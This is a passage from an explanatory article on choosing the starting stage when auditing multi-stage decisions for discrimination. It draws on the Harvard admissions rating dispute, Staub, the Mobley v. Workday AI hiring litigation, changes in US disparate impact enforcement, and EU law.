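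Harvard admitted only about one applicant in twenty, so these effects are large relative to the admission rate. In a later article with two co-authors, Arcidiacono calculated that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate without the penalty. The table also shows that the rating explains only part of the disagreement. Arcidiacono left recruited athletes, children of alumni and some other favoured groups out of his main sample, while Card included them. Card also estimated the model separately for each year and adjusted for parents' occupations.

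The argument about the personal rating is largely about where the process begins. Teachers and school counsellors write letters, an admissions officer reads them and assigns the rating, and a committee votes. A model that includes the rating can detect only discrimination outside the rating, such as at the vote. Leaving the rating out lets the model also detect discrimination by the officer who assigned it, but the estimate of discrimination then wrongly includes the effect of any real differences between applicants that only the rating records.

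Both models will be wrong if the personal rating reflects both officers' bias and real differences in the letters and essays. Suppose that among applicants with equal academic records, 20% of white applicants and 16% of Asian American applicants get a high personal rating. The committee admits 30% of applicants with a high rating and 5% of the rest, whatever their race, so it admits 10% of the white applicants and 9% of the Asian American applicants. The gap is 1 percentage point in the model without the rating and zero in the model with it. Suppose also that officers' bias accounts for one of the four points between 20% and 16%, and the letters and essays for the other three. The effect of Harvard's own perception of race is then a quarter of a point, which is neither model's estimate.

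The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, ruled for Harvard in 2019. She considered models with and without the personal rating reasonable and treated both as evidence. She thought most of the gap in ratings probably came from material sent to Harvard, such as recommendations that race had already affected, or from real differences between applicants. She accepted that implicit bias among admissions officers might have contributed, but found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. In effect, she treated the process as starting when the file arrived at Harvard, so she didn't count anything teachers had done. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2020.

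The Supreme Court reversed the result in 2023 on different grounds. It held that Harvard's open consideration of race in admissions was unlawful, and noted the lower court's finding that this had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. That figure measures the effect of the admissions policy as a whole, not of bias in the personal rating. The Court did not decide between Arcidiacono and Card, or say when an expert may adjust for a rating that the defendant assigned. That question will probably come up again, because admissions officers can still infer race from a name or an essay, and the inference could affect a subjective rating.

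### Bias that reaches an unbiased decider

Courts have often counted what earlier deciders did when they work for the same employer, so disparate treatment law does not always favour starting at the last stage. The argument for starting there is that the law is concerned with intent and the last decider is the one who acts. Burroughs's ruling gives this some support, since she excluded what outsiders had done.

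The clearest example is Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011). Vincent Staub, a hospital technician, belonged to the Army Reserve, and his supervisors resented his absences for military duty. One of them accused him of breaking a work rule. A vice president of human resources, who wasn't hostile to his service, reviewed his personnel file and fired him. An audit that started with her decision would have found no effect of Staub's military service, because she would have fired anyone with that file. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable if a supervisor, out of hostility to his service, did something intended to get him fired, and that act was a *proximate cause* of the firing (roughly, a cause that isn't too remote from the result). Lawyers call this the *cat's paw* theory. The case arose under a law protecting members of the armed forces, but lower courts have also applied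 the theory to race and sex discrimination.

When the last stage has too little data, a court may also infer discrimination there from discrimination at earlier stages. In 1978 the Drug Enforcement Administration had about 2,000 special agents, of whom 7% were Black, so there were few senior promotions of Black agents to analyse. When Black agents sued, the trial judge inferred discrimination in senior promotions partly because the agency had discriminated in the assignments, evaluations and discipline that counted towards them. The appeals court upheld this inference. The US State Department had similar control over diplomats' careers in *Palmer v. Shultz* (1987). It assigned them to posts and rated their past performance and potential in annual evaluations. An expert who adjusted assignments for those ratings would have been using one of the department's decisions to excuse another.

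Kline and Walters similarly expect courts to treat the use of racially distinctive names at any point in the hiring process as a pretext for discrimination, even if an employer uses the names only to guess at an applicant's family background. A blind ranking model therefore doesn't make a biased filter before it lawful.

However, these cases don't let a plaintiff go back indefinitely. In the company example, a manager might have marked an employee down five years before the promotion round, without thinking about promotion. The Staub test requires intent to bring about an adverse employment action, so it might not cover this, although the appraisal could be unlawful in itself. Deadlines also limit how far back a claim can go. In Ledbetter v. Goodyear (2007), Lilly Ledbetter claimed that supervisors had given her poor evaluations because of her sex and that these had held down her pay for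 years. The Supreme Court held that she had sued too late, because the decisions that set her pay were outside the filing period. Congress changed the law in 2009 so that each pay cheque based on a discriminatory pay decision restarts the filing period, but the change covers pay, not every decision an old evaluation might affect.

### Mobley v. Workday

When different organisations control different stages, a court also has to decide which of them is responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to manage hiring, and got none of them. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging intentional discrimination by race and age, and disparate impact by race, age and disability.

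In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but found it plausible that its software had a disparate impact, as the law firm Cooley explains in *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Lin rejected Workday's argument that employment law doesn't cover software vendors. Federal law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program performs that function.

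Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if vendors were exempt, nobody would be liable. As in Staub, the person with the intent is not the person who makes the final decision, but here they also work for different companies.

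If an employer chooses a cut-off and Workday's software merely applies it, the employer alone is responsible. Lin compares the software in that case to a spreadsheet. Employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to a vendor, so an employer and its vendor may both be liable for the same stage.

Lin made the distinction more precise in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025), which let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. An applicant qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. Applicants don't qualify if the software screened them only on criteria the employer had chosen. Candidate Skills Match, one of the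 disputed features, compares an application with the job advertisement and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

The claim therefore starts at the AI's assessment and, to some extent, ends there too. Lin held that people seeking a court order to change the software need to show only that it denied them an equal chance to compete, not that they were qualified or would have got the job. In the notation used for the company, the outcome is M, the result of the filter, rather than Y, the final decision. An applicant seeking compensation may still have to prove a loss at the end of the process.

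The plaintiffs have since added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In June 2026 Lin let the California claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law protects only employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to the trade publication HR Dive. If that view is right, no disparate impact claim under the federal age law can start with hiring. Lin rejected Workday's argument, and in July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

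The plaintiffs have had trouble getting data that connects one stage to the next. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that Workday's bias tests of its own software were confidential legal work, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which Workday had no right to demand from them. To follow an applicant from an AI score to a hiring decision, the plaintiffs may need records from hundreds of employers.

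Workday has used this to its advantage. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them, that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each employer's recruiters made the decisions. The plaintiffs' expert hasn't analysed age, because the data don't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

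Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features do no harm, because most job applications end that way. A useful comparison would need the rates for older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. But Workday's point does expose a gap in the plaintiffs' evidence. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminates.

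### What federal agencies have stopped enforcing

Mobley's surviving claims all rest on disparate impact, which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing. On 23 April 2025, about three weeks before Lin let other applicants join Mobley's case, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. It gave disparate impact cases low priority and required the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to review those it had open. In September 2025 the commission told its staff to close them all.

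One of those cases illustrates the choice of starting point. Maatman and colleagues describe a complaint by Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver who lost her job after missing her delivery quotas. She argued that the quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. If Amazon would have dismissed a man with the same record, changing her perceived sex at the dismissal, or at any stage after Amazon set the quota, makes no difference. She may have a disparate impact claim, but she has no disparate treatment claim unless someone treated her differently at an earlier stage, perhaps by giving women worse routes. Cross sued the commission for dropping her case. In November 2025 a judge dismissed that suit because she had no standing to challenge the commission's choices, and suggested that she sue Amazon instead.

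Where disparate impact claims are available, a plaintiff can challenge a neutral rule without identifying who caused the disadvantage it passes on. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, call this transfer of disadvantage *cascading bias*. Their examples include a suit against SafeRent, whose tenant-screening score used credit histories. The plaintiffs argued that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have poor credit for historical reasons, and that the score ignored the guaranteed rent from housing vouchers. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change the score, so no court ruled on the argument. By contrast, when New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated by sex, it accepted credit scores, debts and income as explanations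 for the bank's decisions and found no violation.

An agency that can bring only disparate treatment cases has to find the stage at which someone responded to people's group membership. If it starts after that stage, it will find no disparate treatment, however large the disparity. The problem is worse with software because courts seldom apply disparate treatment to automated decisions. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the difficulty of ascribing intent to an algorithm, but note that some people would apply disparate treatment to models that take a protected characteristic as an input.

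Disparate impact claims also depend on which stage is examined. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 22.9% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the favourable final result didn't excuse the test, because the law protects the individuals who failed it. An auditor who reported only the effect on promotions would have missed the test's disparate impact.

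At the end of 2026, the law on disparate impact differs by area. The Justice Department's December 2025 rule removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive its funding. Private plaintiffs can't bring those claims themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they have no right to sue under such regulations. They can sue over disparate impact in employment, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion on selection procedures doesn't bind the courts, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's plan to withdraw its old hiring guidelines was still a proposal when it went to the White House.

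Private plaintiffs still face a hard standard of proof. Once an employer has shown a business need, the plaintiffs have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well, which for software could mean building another model. Cen and colleagues propose a way to estimate whether such an alternative exists by training as few as seven small models, but they have tested it only on simulated data.

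### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

European Union law makes a similar distinction but gives less weight to intent. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation, on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin. The other person can be hypothetical, so the test resembles a comparison of potential outcomes. A claimant doesn't have to prove a discriminatory motive, and an employer can justify direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

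A biased appraisal followed by a blind ranking model could therefore lead to a direct discrimination claim about the appraisal and an indirect discrimination claim about the ranking. A court still has to choose a starting point when it interprets "comparable situation". If a manager unfairly rated a woman's strong work as middling, the court must decide whether to compare her with a man rated middling or with a man whose work was equally strong.

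EU law can also spare claimants from identifying the stage. In the Danfoss case (1989), a Danish company gave workers in the same pay grade individual supplements for things like flexibility and training. Women earned nearly 7% less than men on average, but nobody outside management could tell how the criteria had produced any particular wage. The European Court of Justice held that when a pay system is this opaque and women in a fairly large group earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. American law has a narrower equivalent. A plaintiff must normally identify the specific practice that causes a disparate impact, but can challenge the whole process if its parts can't be separated for analysis.
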